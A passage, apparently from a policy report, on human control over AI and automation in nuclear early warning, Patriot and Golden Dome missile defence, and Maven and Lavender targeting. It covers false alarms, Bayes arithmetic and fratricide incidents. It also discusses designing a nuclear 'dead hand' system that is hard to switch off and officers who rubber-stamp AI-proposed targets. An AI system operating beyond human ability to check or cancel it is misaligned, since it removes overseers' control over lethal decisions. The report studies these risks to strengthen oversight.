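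In November 2024, China joined the United States in stating publicly that humans must maintain control of nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) calls this a valuable first step but says much work remains.

These commitments protect the authority to launch but barely address the warning picture, the account of events that reaches the president during those few minutes. A president has the same authority whether advisers report 200 incoming missiles or none, but is far more likely to use it if they report 200. An AI system that produced the warning picture could therefore greatly influence the decision without breaking any of these commitments.

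### Three false alarms

The best evidence of how people respond to a false warning comes from the Cold War. On 9 November 1979, displays at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command responsible for missile warning, showed a large Soviet attack. So did displays at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles. The attack was a simulation. Press reports blamed a staff member for loading a training tape, but the National Security Archive describes test software that somehow reached the live display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the precise failure could not be replicated.

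Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, without him on board. Officers called off the alert because neither the satellites nor the radars showed any sign of an attack, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. Some had been sceptical from the start because relations with Moscow were fairly calm, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* notes. Even so, NORAD needed eight minutes to be confident that there was no attack, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, so a president with six minutes to decide might not have had that answer in time.

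In June 1980, a faulty computer chip worth 46 cents caused false alarms of incoming missiles. NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other command posts by sending a message with the number of incoming missiles, normally zero. The chip changed some of the zeros to twos. Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) uses declassified documents to reconstruct what happened as a result.

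At 2.25 a.m. on 3 June, the display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes, the duty controller had ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. NORAD reported at 2.28 that no sensor had detected anything. But at 2.31 the display showed 2,020 land-based missiles, and at 2.37 a display in the Pentagon showed 200 submarine-launched missiles. The Pentagon display later showed 220 land-based missiles and indicated that all of them had already landed.

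By then everyone at the command posts was convinced that the data were wrong, according to a Senate report that Podvig cites. Yet at 2.49 the Pentagon's duty officer raised the alert a level, to a conference for more senior commanders. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off two minutes later. The alert lasted 33 minutes. Three days later the same fault recurred, and the bomber crews went back to their aircraft.

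Officers at these command posts could compare NORAD's summary with data they received directly from the satellites and some of the radars. Podvig thinks they still gave the faulty display too much weight because their checklists had no step for distrusting it. He concludes that having a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything". He seems right about the engines and the conference, although the officers did reject the alarm before anyone did something irreversible.

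The third alarm came on 26 September 1983, when a new Soviet satellite system reported the launch of one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that the alarm was false. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, his main reason was that the United States would have attacked with a barrage rather than five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites. Ground radar, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual.

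Several levels of command stood between Petrov and any decision, and Soviet forces planned to wait for nuclear explosions on their own territory before retaliating, so he probably did not prevent a nuclear war single-handed, despite popular accounts. But his false alarm was harder to identify than the American ones of 1979 and 1980. In those cases the sensors worked and the faults were in later stages of the warning system, so anyone who looked at the sensor data could find the mistake. In 1983 the satellite system itself was wrong, and Petrov needed a different kind of sensor as well as his own idea of what a real attack would look like.

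### What an alarm proves

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, shows why a second source matters so much. The following figures are illustrative. Suppose that a real attack has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening on a given day, that a warning system detects 99.9% of real attacks, and that it gives a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000. When the alarm sounds, the chance that the attack is real is

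(0.999 × 0.00001) ÷ (0.999 × 0.00001 + 0.0001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.09, or about 9%.

Over ten million days, attacks would come on 100, and the system would detect nearly all of them. It would also give about 1,000 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in eleven would be real. Even with an excellent system, most alarms would be false because attacks are so rare.

If a second system is just as good and fails for entirely separate reasons, an alarm from it as well would raise the chance of a real attack from 9% to 99.9%, while its silence would lower the chance to about 1 in 10,000. This is why the silent radars of 1979 were powerful evidence against an attack.

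The second system is much less useful if the two can fail together. If one in ten of the first system's false alarms has a cause that also fools the second, two alarms mean a real attack only about half the time. If both screens display the output of the same software, the second adds nothing, and the chance of a real attack is still 9%. An officer who saw both screens agree would probably think an attack much more likely than that.

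The chance that an alarm is real also depends on politics. In a severe crisis, the chance of an attack on a given day might be 1 in 1,000, and the same alarm would then be real about 91% of the time. No sensor can measure the chance of an attack before the alarm, so someone has to judge how likely the other government is to attack. Presidents have advisers to help with such judgments.

### The Pentagon's request for data-fusion software

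In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the part of the Pentagon that buys technology from commercial companies, asked for AI software to combine many of these sources. Its *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* describes a tool to combine satellite images, radar data, live video and classified intelligence reports into one continuously updated account of space and missile threats. The software must display new data or make them available within 5 seconds of arrival, with a goal of 2 seconds. It must produce displays for human operators and direct feeds for automated command systems.

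The Pentagon has requested prototypes of an AI tool that identifies missile attacks, with proposals due by 24 September. The request does not show that the Pentagon already has such a system, but a successful prototype could lead to a production contract without another competition. The request does not mention nuclear warning, and *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) treats it as a missile defence project, where even less time is available than in nuclear warning. But a tool that identifies missile attacks would be an obvious candidate for nuclear warning, and *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) discusses it in that context.

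The delay the Pentagon is willing to accept is tiny compared with the three minutes warning crews have for their first assessment. If software did most of that assessment, the president might gain a minute or two. The greater risk is to the independent evidence that exposed the earlier false alarms.

If the command posts had used one fused display in June 1980, good software might have detected within seconds that no sensor supported the count of 200 missiles, and shown nothing. But if the fault had been in the fusion software itself, every command post would have shown the same false attack. Officers in 1980 could see that their displays contradicted one another. A fused display would be more consistent and therefore more convincing, even when it was wrong.

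The Pentagon has asked for some protection against this. The software must give each alert a confidence score and show its reasoning and a record of where its data came from. With that record, an officer could telephone the crew of the radar that produced an alert, much as NORAD's staff did in 1979. The call helps only if the crew still looks at its own raw data and not at the fused picture. If the software invented the signal, its record of the source may be wrong as well.

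Confidence scores are easy to misread. A score of 99.9% might mean that an object is almost certainly a missile or that an attack is almost certainly under way. In an illustrative case, the system detects 99.9% of attacks, but only 9% of its alarms are real. A president with six minutes to decide has little time to ask what the score measures.

An officer who also reads intelligence reports may count the same fact twice. Suppose the software has already taken a crisis into account and reports a 91% chance of a real attack. The officer knows about the crisis and thinks it makes an attack a hundred times more likely, so she raises the estimate to 99.9%. In 1979, knowledge of the political situation was a separate reason for doubt. Once the software takes that knowledge into account, people can no longer use it as an independent check unless they know how much weight the software gave it.

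### How AI could reduce false alarms

Agahi describes several ways AI could make warning more accurate. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to classify it as a missile or something else. AI could also compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of known launches, or look for patterns in sensor readings that suggest a broken instrument.

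If AI cut false alarms in the illustrative case from 1 day in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, an alarm would be real about half the time instead of 9%. Presidents would also face fewer false alarms, which may matter more. Some of the historical failures look fairly easy to catch. A relatively simple program that compared NORAD's messages with the sensor data would have found the fault of June 1980 almost at once, and the Pentagon could add one without giving up any existing checks.

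It is hard to show that a more ambitious system is that accurate. One false alarm in 10,000 days is about one every 27 years, and one in 100,000 days is about one every 274 years. Nobody can test a warning system for that long. Engineers can test it on real missile launches and simulated attacks, but they have no recording of a real nuclear attack. Smaller faults are more common, and NORAD told the Senate inquiry that its equipment sent false information two or three times a year. Records of such incidents would help, although NORAD did not keep any before June 1980.

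A more accurate system would also change how people respond to it. Officers who have seen it work correctly for fifteen years have good reason to trust it, but automation bias could make them trust it more than its record justifies. They may then find a false alarm harder to reject than their predecessors did. Agahi adds that AI may detect launches well but lack the political and military context to judge whether a launch is a threat. Petrov relied on that kind of context when he reasoned about the five missiles.

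### The Pentagon's priorities and fail-safe reviews

It is not clear how much of this the American military has adopted. Scharre and Depp judged in June 2026 that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating its AI efforts on planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work. They added that some nuclear work continued, such as using AI to protect command systems from cyber attack.

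The head of Strategic Command had sounded more enthusiastic in March, when he called AI and machine learning "now integral" to his command's mission. Daryl Kimball quotes him in the speech *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026). The two statements are compatible, because the commander was talking about analysing large amounts of data and did not mention warning. A command could use AI daily in its offices and still rely on human crews with older equipment to assess an attack.

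The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) argues that governments do not understand well enough where AI has already entered their nuclear systems. It questions what human control means if leaders rely on AI assessments, or if AI speeds up events so much that people need AI to keep pace. It calls for every country with nuclear weapons to conduct fail-safe reviews, which are regular, independent examinations of whether nuclear and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use.

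Reviewers have traditionally assumed that a system behaves largely as its designers intended and that engineers can test it adequately. The Nuclear Threat Initiative doubts that either assumption holds once AI is involved. A review could test how officers respond by recreating the conditions of June 1980 in an exercise. The organisers would show a false attack on the fused display but none in the raw sensor data, and time how long the officers took to reject it. If they needed more than six minutes, the president's right to decide would offer less protection than the law implies.

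### Leaders who automate threats on purpose

A leader might also hand a nuclear decision to a machine deliberately. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) explains why this could be tempting. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite a devastating reply. If a computer would carry out the threat automatically, the other side can no longer hope that the leader will decide against it.

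Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed British members of parliament and the general public about a scenario in which Russia invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack on NATO countries, such as Britain, that came to Estonia's aid. Respondents found the threat more credible when Russia had automated it, and were more willing to back down. The crisis was hypothetical, though, and a real government would first want evidence that the automated system existed and that Russia could not switch it off.

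The Soviet Union built a similar system for defence, known as Perimeter or Dead Hand. It monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear attack, and if it could not reach the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to a junior officer in a bunker. The system was only partly automatic, since the officer still had to act. Schwartz and Horowitz mention that Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs its own dead hand.

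A leader who automates a threat wants the machine to act without him, so he has not, at least at first, lost control to a reserved domain. But the threat is most convincing when nobody can cancel it, so the designers would have reason to make the system hard to switch off. An elected president who inherited it might then be bound by a choice she never made, much as Aylwin was by Pinochet's constitution.

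### Applying the four tests

Nuclear warning meets the speed test partly because governments choose to keep the option of launching on warning. Missiles take as long to arrive as they did in 1980, but a government that gave up that option could take days to decide how to respond, because missile submarines can wait months for an order. Blair recommends giving it up and scrapping the land-based missiles that an enemy could destroy in their silos. A hospital under cyber attack has no equivalent way to give itself more time.

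Presidents have found it harder than it sounds to reduce reliance on launch on warning. Barack Obama told the Pentagon to rely on it less and to find ways of giving the president more time. Blair reported in 2018 that military exercises still put presidents under pressure to decide within minutes. If he is right, this case resembles Chile more closely than anything AI has yet done, because an elected president gave a lawful instruction and practice hardly changed. The evidence is limited, however. Blair co-founded a movement to abolish nuclear weapons, and the vulnerability of the silos would have made the instruction hard to carry out even if officers had been willing.

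AI could change early warning most by making it more opaque. In 1979 and 1980, officers could check false warnings against sensors that did not depend on the faulty equipment. There is no public evidence that the United States has given up this independent check. A single AI system that combined data from every source would meet the opacity test if it replaced the separate feeds, but would be much less of a problem if it ran alongside them.

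The United States depends completely on missile warning, since no president would switch it off altogether, but so far it seems to depend little on AI to provide that warning. After the second alarm of June 1980, NORAD switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software, which is a good example of a fallback. The AI equivalent would be a warning display that did not use the AI model, with crews who practised on it regularly.

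Nuclear early warning involves major policy choices. They include whether to launch, but also settings that look technical, such as how many false alarms a country should tolerate to avoid missing a real attack, and how far a political crisis should raise the software's estimate of the chance of an attack. As with the border gates, a contractor may end up choosing both settings.

Whoever assembles the warning picture would be most likely to hold a practical veto. Officers at NORAD and Strategic Command do this at present, and a software supplier could join them. The AI system would hold the veto only if the president's approval became a formality, which the law on human control might not prevent. A more useful rule would require at least one satellite feed and one radar feed to reach the command posts without passing through the software that combines sensor data.

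## Missile defence

Missile defence means destroying a missile in flight, usually with another missile, called an interceptor. A president may have six minutes to respond to a nuclear warning, but a missile defence crew may have one minute or less. Since the 1980s the US armed forces have therefore fielded systems that can fire without waiting for approval. These systems follow rules that engineers wrote, and the older ones contain little that anyone would now call AI. But they are the best evidence of what happens when a government delegates lethal decisions to a machine, because they have fired in wars, killed people on their own side and prompted official inquiries.

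### How Aegis and Patriot fire

Aegis is the air and missile defence system on US Navy destroyers and cruisers. The crew programs it in advance with rules that identify threats by features such as speed, height and direction. In the less automatic modes, the computer uses these rules to pick out targets and a person decides whether to fire. In the most automatic mode, the ship fires at anything that matches the rules. The captain chooses which rules are active, and the crew can block firing with a switch.

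Keeping a person in the loop does not prevent fatal mistakes. In July 1988 the crew of an Aegis cruiser, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Some of the crew believed the plane was descending towards them, although the ship's data showed it climbing.

The US Army's land-based Patriot system has two modes. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of experience working on Patriot, describes them in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise Patriot to fire. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can also abort the interceptor after launch, but has few other ways to influence an engagement once it begins.

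A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an early-1970s system for stopping a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower down, where there may be many friendly aircraft. When the army fielded Patriot in January 1984, the official guidance was not to use the automatic mode.

In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq's Scud missiles came too fast for operators to approve each step, so crews switched to automatic mode. The army was so pleased with the results that it kept relying on that mode after the war. It also gave operators less training and put less experienced people in the crews. Hawley warned about this in a 1992 paper, but to no effect. The original restriction on automatic mode seems to have lapsed mainly because the mode had worked once.

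### The shootdowns of 2003

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado jet was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the battery crew's screen showed it heading straight for them. They had about one minute to decide, and fired in self-defence, killing both men in the Tornado instantly.

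The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that several protections had failed together. The Tornado's identification system, which should have answered the battery's radio query automatically, had a fault that the aircrew did not know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler identification check. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had poor information about what else was in the air.

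The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile was also very broad, because engineers had based it on weapons from around the world. The inquiry thought it should have covered only the missiles Iraq was known to have. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and taught them little about recognising false alarms.

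Commanders responded by telling batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that Patriot could stay in automatic mode but not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Less than two weeks later, according to Hawley, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile on the radar. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer only meant to prepare, but either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, so the extra human step caused the first available launcher to fire. With no missile to find, the interceptor found a US Navy F-18 and killed its pilot.

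The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused any damage or loss of life. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties over the same period, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles. With millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat, even a very rare error was likely to happen eventually, as with nuclear false alarms. By Hawley's count, two of Patriot's eleven engagements hit friendly aircraft.

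The board found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but not the war that took place, and recommended giving operators more control. A US Army inquiry criticised training that emphasised "rote drills" over critical thinking. It also recommended reprimanding the officer at battalion headquarters for not aborting the interceptor after launch. Hawley thought this unfair, and the recommendation fits poorly with the other findings, because the army had trained its crews to trust the system.

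After the second shootdown, the US Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, required the batteries to get specific permission for every shot, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this, so the decision in effect took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot had to stop. The episode shows that people can take back an automated lethal decision within days, but it doesn't show what they would do if missiles were still landing.

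### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), issued that January, appears to be the latest public version as of early December 2026. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before it enters service. Two are political appointees, and the third is the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-ranking military officer.

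The directive exempts some defensive weapons from this senior review. These weapons select and engage objects rather than people, under an operator's supervision, to defend a base or a crewed vehicle, ship or aircraft against "time-critical or saturation attacks". A saturation attack has too many missiles for people to handle individually. Exempt weapons must still pass realistic tests and give operators a clear way to switch them off, but nobody has to approve each shot. The 2023 version also covers networked defence, in which the weapon is somewhere other than the base it protects.

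The exemption depends on a weapon's intended targets. Patriot's intended targets in 2003 were missiles, and the three airmen died because the system misidentified their aircraft as missiles or, in the F-18's case, reported a missile that was not there.

In June 2026 a Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive an operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). This is hard to reconcile with the directive's text, since an operator who only supervises an autonomous weapon is on the loop rather than in it. Outsiders also cannot easily check how the Pentagon applies the rules. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the senior review.

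On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary that month about the risks of a rapid rewrite, and asked what would protect American and allied troops if the new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego 2026).

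### Golden Dome and the boost phase

Golden Dome is President Trump's plan for a missile shield over the whole United States. He ordered it in January 2025, and that May he put the cost at $175 billion and promised to finish it in about three years. It would connect existing defences on land and at sea with new sensors and weapons, including interceptors in orbit. As of late 2026, the orbiting interceptors are still in development, so any account of how much their operators would get to decide is a forecast.

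The interceptors would aim to hit missiles during the boost phase, the first few minutes of flight, when the engines are burning. A missile is a good target then because its exhaust is bright and it has not yet released its warheads or any decoys. Once the engines stop, the defence has to find small, cold objects in space. The interceptors would be in orbit because they must already be nearby to hit a missile that early, and missiles may take off from deep inside Russia or China, far from any American ship or base.

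A study group of the American Physical Society published a detailed analysis of the timing in 2003. It used a burn time of about 170 seconds for an intercontinental missile with solid fuel. Satellites would need roughly 45 seconds to see the missile and track it well enough to aim. Suppose the nearest interceptor is 400 kilometres away and covers 4 kilometres a second, so that it needs 100 seconds to arrive. The time left for a decision is

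170 − 45 − 100 = 25 seconds.

In practice there would be less than 25 seconds, because the interceptor has to strike before the missile's engines have nearly finished burning. The Pentagon would accept a five-second delay from its new data-fusion software, which would use up a fifth of the 25 seconds. In the nuclear launch procedure, just explaining the options to the president takes at least 30 seconds.

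Older liquid-fuel missiles burn for longer, about 240 seconds in the same study. With the other figures unchanged, that would leave 95 seconds, though slower missiles also take longer to climb above the clouds, where satellites can see them. That might be enough time for an officer on duty to make a real decision, but not for a president who was asleep.

A government could buy more time with more interceptors. Each second of waiting shortens an interceptor's reach by 4 kilometres, so there have to be more of them in orbit for one to be close enough. The area an interceptor can cover depends on the square of its reach, which gives the following rough comparison for a solid-fuelled missile:

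| Time kept for a decision | Interceptor's reach | Size of fleet needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 km | 1 |
| 25 seconds | 400 km | 1.6 times as large |
| 60 seconds | 260 km | 3.7 times as large |

Allowing one minute for human judgement would almost quadruple the number of interceptors needed. If the budget is fixed, engineers will be under pressure to reduce the decision time towards zero. The choice of how many satellites to buy could therefore take the decision to fire interceptors away from the president years before any attack.

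Deciding whether to intercept a missile in its boost phase, while its engines are burning, is also harder than the decision a Patriot crew faces. Nobody can be sure at that point where the missile will land, and a rocket carrying a satellite can look much like one carrying a warhead. Waiting for certainty means missing the boost phase, but firing early may destroy another nuclear power's satellite launch or test flight.

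Golden Dome's orbiting interceptors would not fit easily into the directive's exemption, because protecting a continent from space is hard to describe as the local defence of a base. If the exemption does not apply, senior officials must approve the weapons twice. Unless the rewritten directive removes these approvals, officials could use each one to ask how much time the design allows for decisions.

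### Control through rules set in advance

Defenders of automatic weapons argue that politicians never approved individual shots. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, objects to talk of humans "in the loop" because it implies constant oversight that even conventional weapons do not have. On this view, people exercise judgement when they authorise force, before the weapon is deployed. Politicians set the rules of engagement, limit where a weapon may operate and decide when to switch it on. Armed forces relied on this kind of pre-authorisation long before they had computers.

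The argument works well for some uses of Patriot. Suppose a defence minister sends a battery to protect one city for the length of a crisis, orders it to fire only at ballistic missiles, and diverts civilian flights around it. She has chosen the place, the period, the targets and the risk to other aircraft, and she can bring the battery home if she changes her mind. She therefore controls the policy even though she approves none of the shots.

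An elected official's control over missile defence becomes nominal when definitions hidden in the software determine what gets shot down. In 2003 the rules of engagement let Patriot crews defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, and few politicians would have refused them that. When the computer classified a British Tornado jet as such a missile, the crew that shot it down was following those rules. There is no sign that any elected official ever considered how the computer defined an anti-radiation missile, although somebody could have narrowed the definition to Iraqi weapons before the war.

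The decision to switch a system on also provides less human control when the system must always stay on. A Patriot battery may spend most of its life in storage or on exercises, but Golden Dome could stop a surprise attack only if it were always ready. One president would switch it on, and later presidents would inherit it. A president could keep the orbiting interceptors on standby except in a crisis, which would preserve more control but give up protection against a surprise attack.

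Geographic limits have a similar problem. A rule that interceptors may fire only at missiles launched from North Korea would be clear and rule out most accidents with other countries. A rule covering Russia or China would need an exception for satellite launches, perhaps for any launch announced a day ahead. An attacker could then announce a satellite launch and fire a missile instead.

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, notes that some weapons could run fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy require it. Patriot's history suggests that such a limit may not last, since the 1984 guidance held only until the first war in which the automatic mode was useful.

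One way to tell real control from nominal control would be to show officials the rules they had signed and ask what the system would do in a dozen situations, including the Tornado's. Officials who mostly answered correctly would have made a real decision, but if the Tornado case surprised them, they would have signed something they did not understand. They would also need to hear about mistakes afterwards, and the Senate's draft defence bill would help by requiring the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress.

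Even well-drafted rules depend on the crew. American air and missile defence has long required "positive human control", but Hawley says that nobody has ever clearly defined the term and that in practice it can mean little more than "having a warm body" at the controls. He supports a high level of automation against large missile attacks, but objects to using it with crews who do not know when to doubt it.

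### The four tests

Missile defence meets the speed test more clearly than cyber defence or nuclear warning. A president can decide not to launch nuclear weapons on warning, but a defender cannot delay responding to a missile that is a minute away. The shortage of time in boost-phase defence is partly a choice, because the United States already has ground-based interceptors designed to hit intercontinental missiles later in their flight, when there are minutes to decide. Those interceptors, however, have to cope with decoys.

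The result of the opacity test depends on whether the battery's crew can check a suspicious track against other radars. The crew that shot down the Tornado had little except its own screen, though investigators could later examine the wreckage and the flight recorder. An interception in the boost phase would be harder to judge even afterwards, because nobody could be sure where the missile would have landed, and officials would be in much the same position as the border minister with her forty refused travellers.

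Missile defence depends heavily on automatic operation against ballistic missiles, but less so against aircraft, where semi-automatic mode is a workable fallback. The air force could withdraw Patriot's authority to fire in 2003 because the threat was nearly over. A government whose cities were under fire would probably accept the loss of several more friendly aircraft before doing the same.

Operating a Patriot battery involves limited policy judgment, since somebody has to decide how much danger to friendly aircraft is acceptable to stop one more missile. Operating interceptors in orbit would involve far more, because a single shot could start a confrontation with Russia or China. An elected president would certainly want to decide whether to fire, but 25 seconds would probably not be enough time.

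In the final seconds, the machine would come close to holding the veto. Over the longer term, the veto is more likely to belong to the officers and contractors who define what counts as a missile and set how many seconds a person has to decide. Elected officials can still overrule them while Golden Dome is being designed, and asking for more time to decide will be easiest before the interceptors are deployed.

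## Military targeting in Gaza and Iran

Military targeting means choosing what or whom to attack, with which weapon, and at what risk to civilians. Targets are often buildings that have stood for decades, so officers planning an attack usually have far more time than a missile defence crew. As far as is publicly known, American and Israeli officers still approve each strike. But software can now propose targets faster than people can examine them, and a government could lose control of how it fights simply because there are too many to review.

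### How Maven turns data into targets

The US military's main targeting software is the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 and used AI to search drone footage that analysts had no time to watch. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the version at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Maven can combine drone video, radar, intercepted signals and written documents on one map.

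Suppose a drone films a truck that may be carrying a missile launcher. A computer-vision model detects the truck, draws a yellow box around it and labels it. An analyst confirms or corrects the label. If an officer then selects the truck as a target, Maven lists the aircraft and missiles that could hit it and ranks them by measures such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The officer picks one and orders the attack on the same screen. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how Maven can then review the damage reports and produce a new list of targets within minutes.

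A person is therefore involved at several points, but the software has already determined much of what that person sees. An analyst can reject a yellow box, but is unlikely to notice a truck the software didn't mark. The Pentagon wrote Directive 3000.09 for weapons, so the directive offers little guidance on how carefully an officer should check a recommendation from software like Maven.

Maven has also included Claude, a large language model from Anthropic, since late 2024. Anthropic has since fallen out with the Pentagon over limits on military use. A language model lets officers ask questions in ordinary English, summarise documents and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Defense One (2026) cautions against treating Claude as the targeting system, since it is only one part of Maven.

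Most of the time saved comes from having information in one place, so officers no longer have to move it by hand between eight or nine systems. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven and about 20 people to match the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 people.

### Lavender

The most detailed account of how approval can work in practice comes from Gaza. +972 Magazine (2024) published an investigation by journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. They said it gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics a person shared with known militants, and at one point had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects. Fortune (2024) could not verify the officers' claims and notes that the article does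 not name them.

Before the army approved extensive use of Lavender, an intelligence unit checked a random sample of its predictions and concluded that 90% were correct, according to Ynet. If that figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were not militants. The true number could well be higher, because the check depended on whom the unit counted as a militant. Lavender's data reportedly included some civil defence workers, so the system might give a rescue worker a high score for behaving like other rescue workers.

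By their own account, officers did little to find these mistakes. According to Longreads (2024), they did not have to examine the raw intelligence or ask why Lavender had marked someone, and they mainly confirmed that the target was male. One officer recalled spending 20 seconds on each target and approving dozens a day. In an interview reprinted by Ednews, he said he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Checking the target's sex would catch a woman Lavender had marked by mistake, but not a male rescue worker.

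The Israeli military (IDF) disputes much of this. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) quotes the IDF telling the Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources and does not list confirmed militants whom the army may attack. The IDF also denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one, and said that its analysts must verify each target independently (The Washington Times, 2024). It says it attacks only military targets and follows the rules of proportionality, which forbid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain.

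Some of these statements are compatible, since an army can order independent checks and still have officers who spend 20 seconds on them. But the denial that any system predicts who is a terrorist contradicts what the six officers said, and outsiders cannot tell which account is true without access to the software. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* makes the same point about access, but concludes from the available evidence that Israel has used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

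### The war against Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. In the first 24 hours, American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS describes as ten times what was possible before Maven. The White House says they had struck more than 13,000 targets after 38 days.

Maven suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to a Washington Post report that The Decoder summarises. The Guardian reported that Maven also recommended weapons and used automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data in seconds.

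These figures do not show how many of the 13,000 targets AI first proposed. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials who say that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, while people compile the lists of fixed ones. For an airfield that has been on a list for twenty years, officers may have used Maven only when choosing the weapon.

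### The strike on the Minab school

One of the first day's strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. It killed more than 150 people, most of them children, and Iranian state media put the toll at 168. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school's site had been hit.

A preliminary US investigation found that Central Command had used target coordinates based on outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*. The school building had once been part of a military base next door. The Decoder reports that the military also missed a note identifying the site as a school. Investigators sent further findings to Central Command in April, and an official later said that the failures went back years and involved several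 layers of possible missteps (Egypt Independent).

In September a fact-finding mission for the UN Human Rights Council concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, not an accidental hit in an attack on the base. Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The White House and the State Department rejected the report. If the mission is right about the point of impact, the missile went where its operators sent it, which fits the preliminary finding of an error in the target data.

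None of these findings attributes the error to AI. Officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. Albergotti's sources think the base was on a target list that people had compiled over decades, and that human reviewers would have checked it again in the day or two before the strike. The reviewers could have asked for a software comparison of old satellite images with newer ones, which showed new walls and a separate entrance, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

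Klare is more open to the possibility that AI played a part. He describes a preliminary assessment that the school ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, though he still calls AI's role unclear. Agahi goes further, citing the strike as an example of the danger of relying on AI assessments without checking the intelligence behind them. The public evidence does not yet support that claim. The pace of the first day may have made reviewers less careful, but this is only a plausible guess.

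The Pentagon's report might settle the question, but in October the Pentagon was planning to withhold it until after the November elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026).

### How much time a reviewer has

Whatever happened at Minab, careful review takes time, and the time available for each target is simple to calculate:

minutes per target = (number of reviewers × hours each × 60) ÷ number of targets

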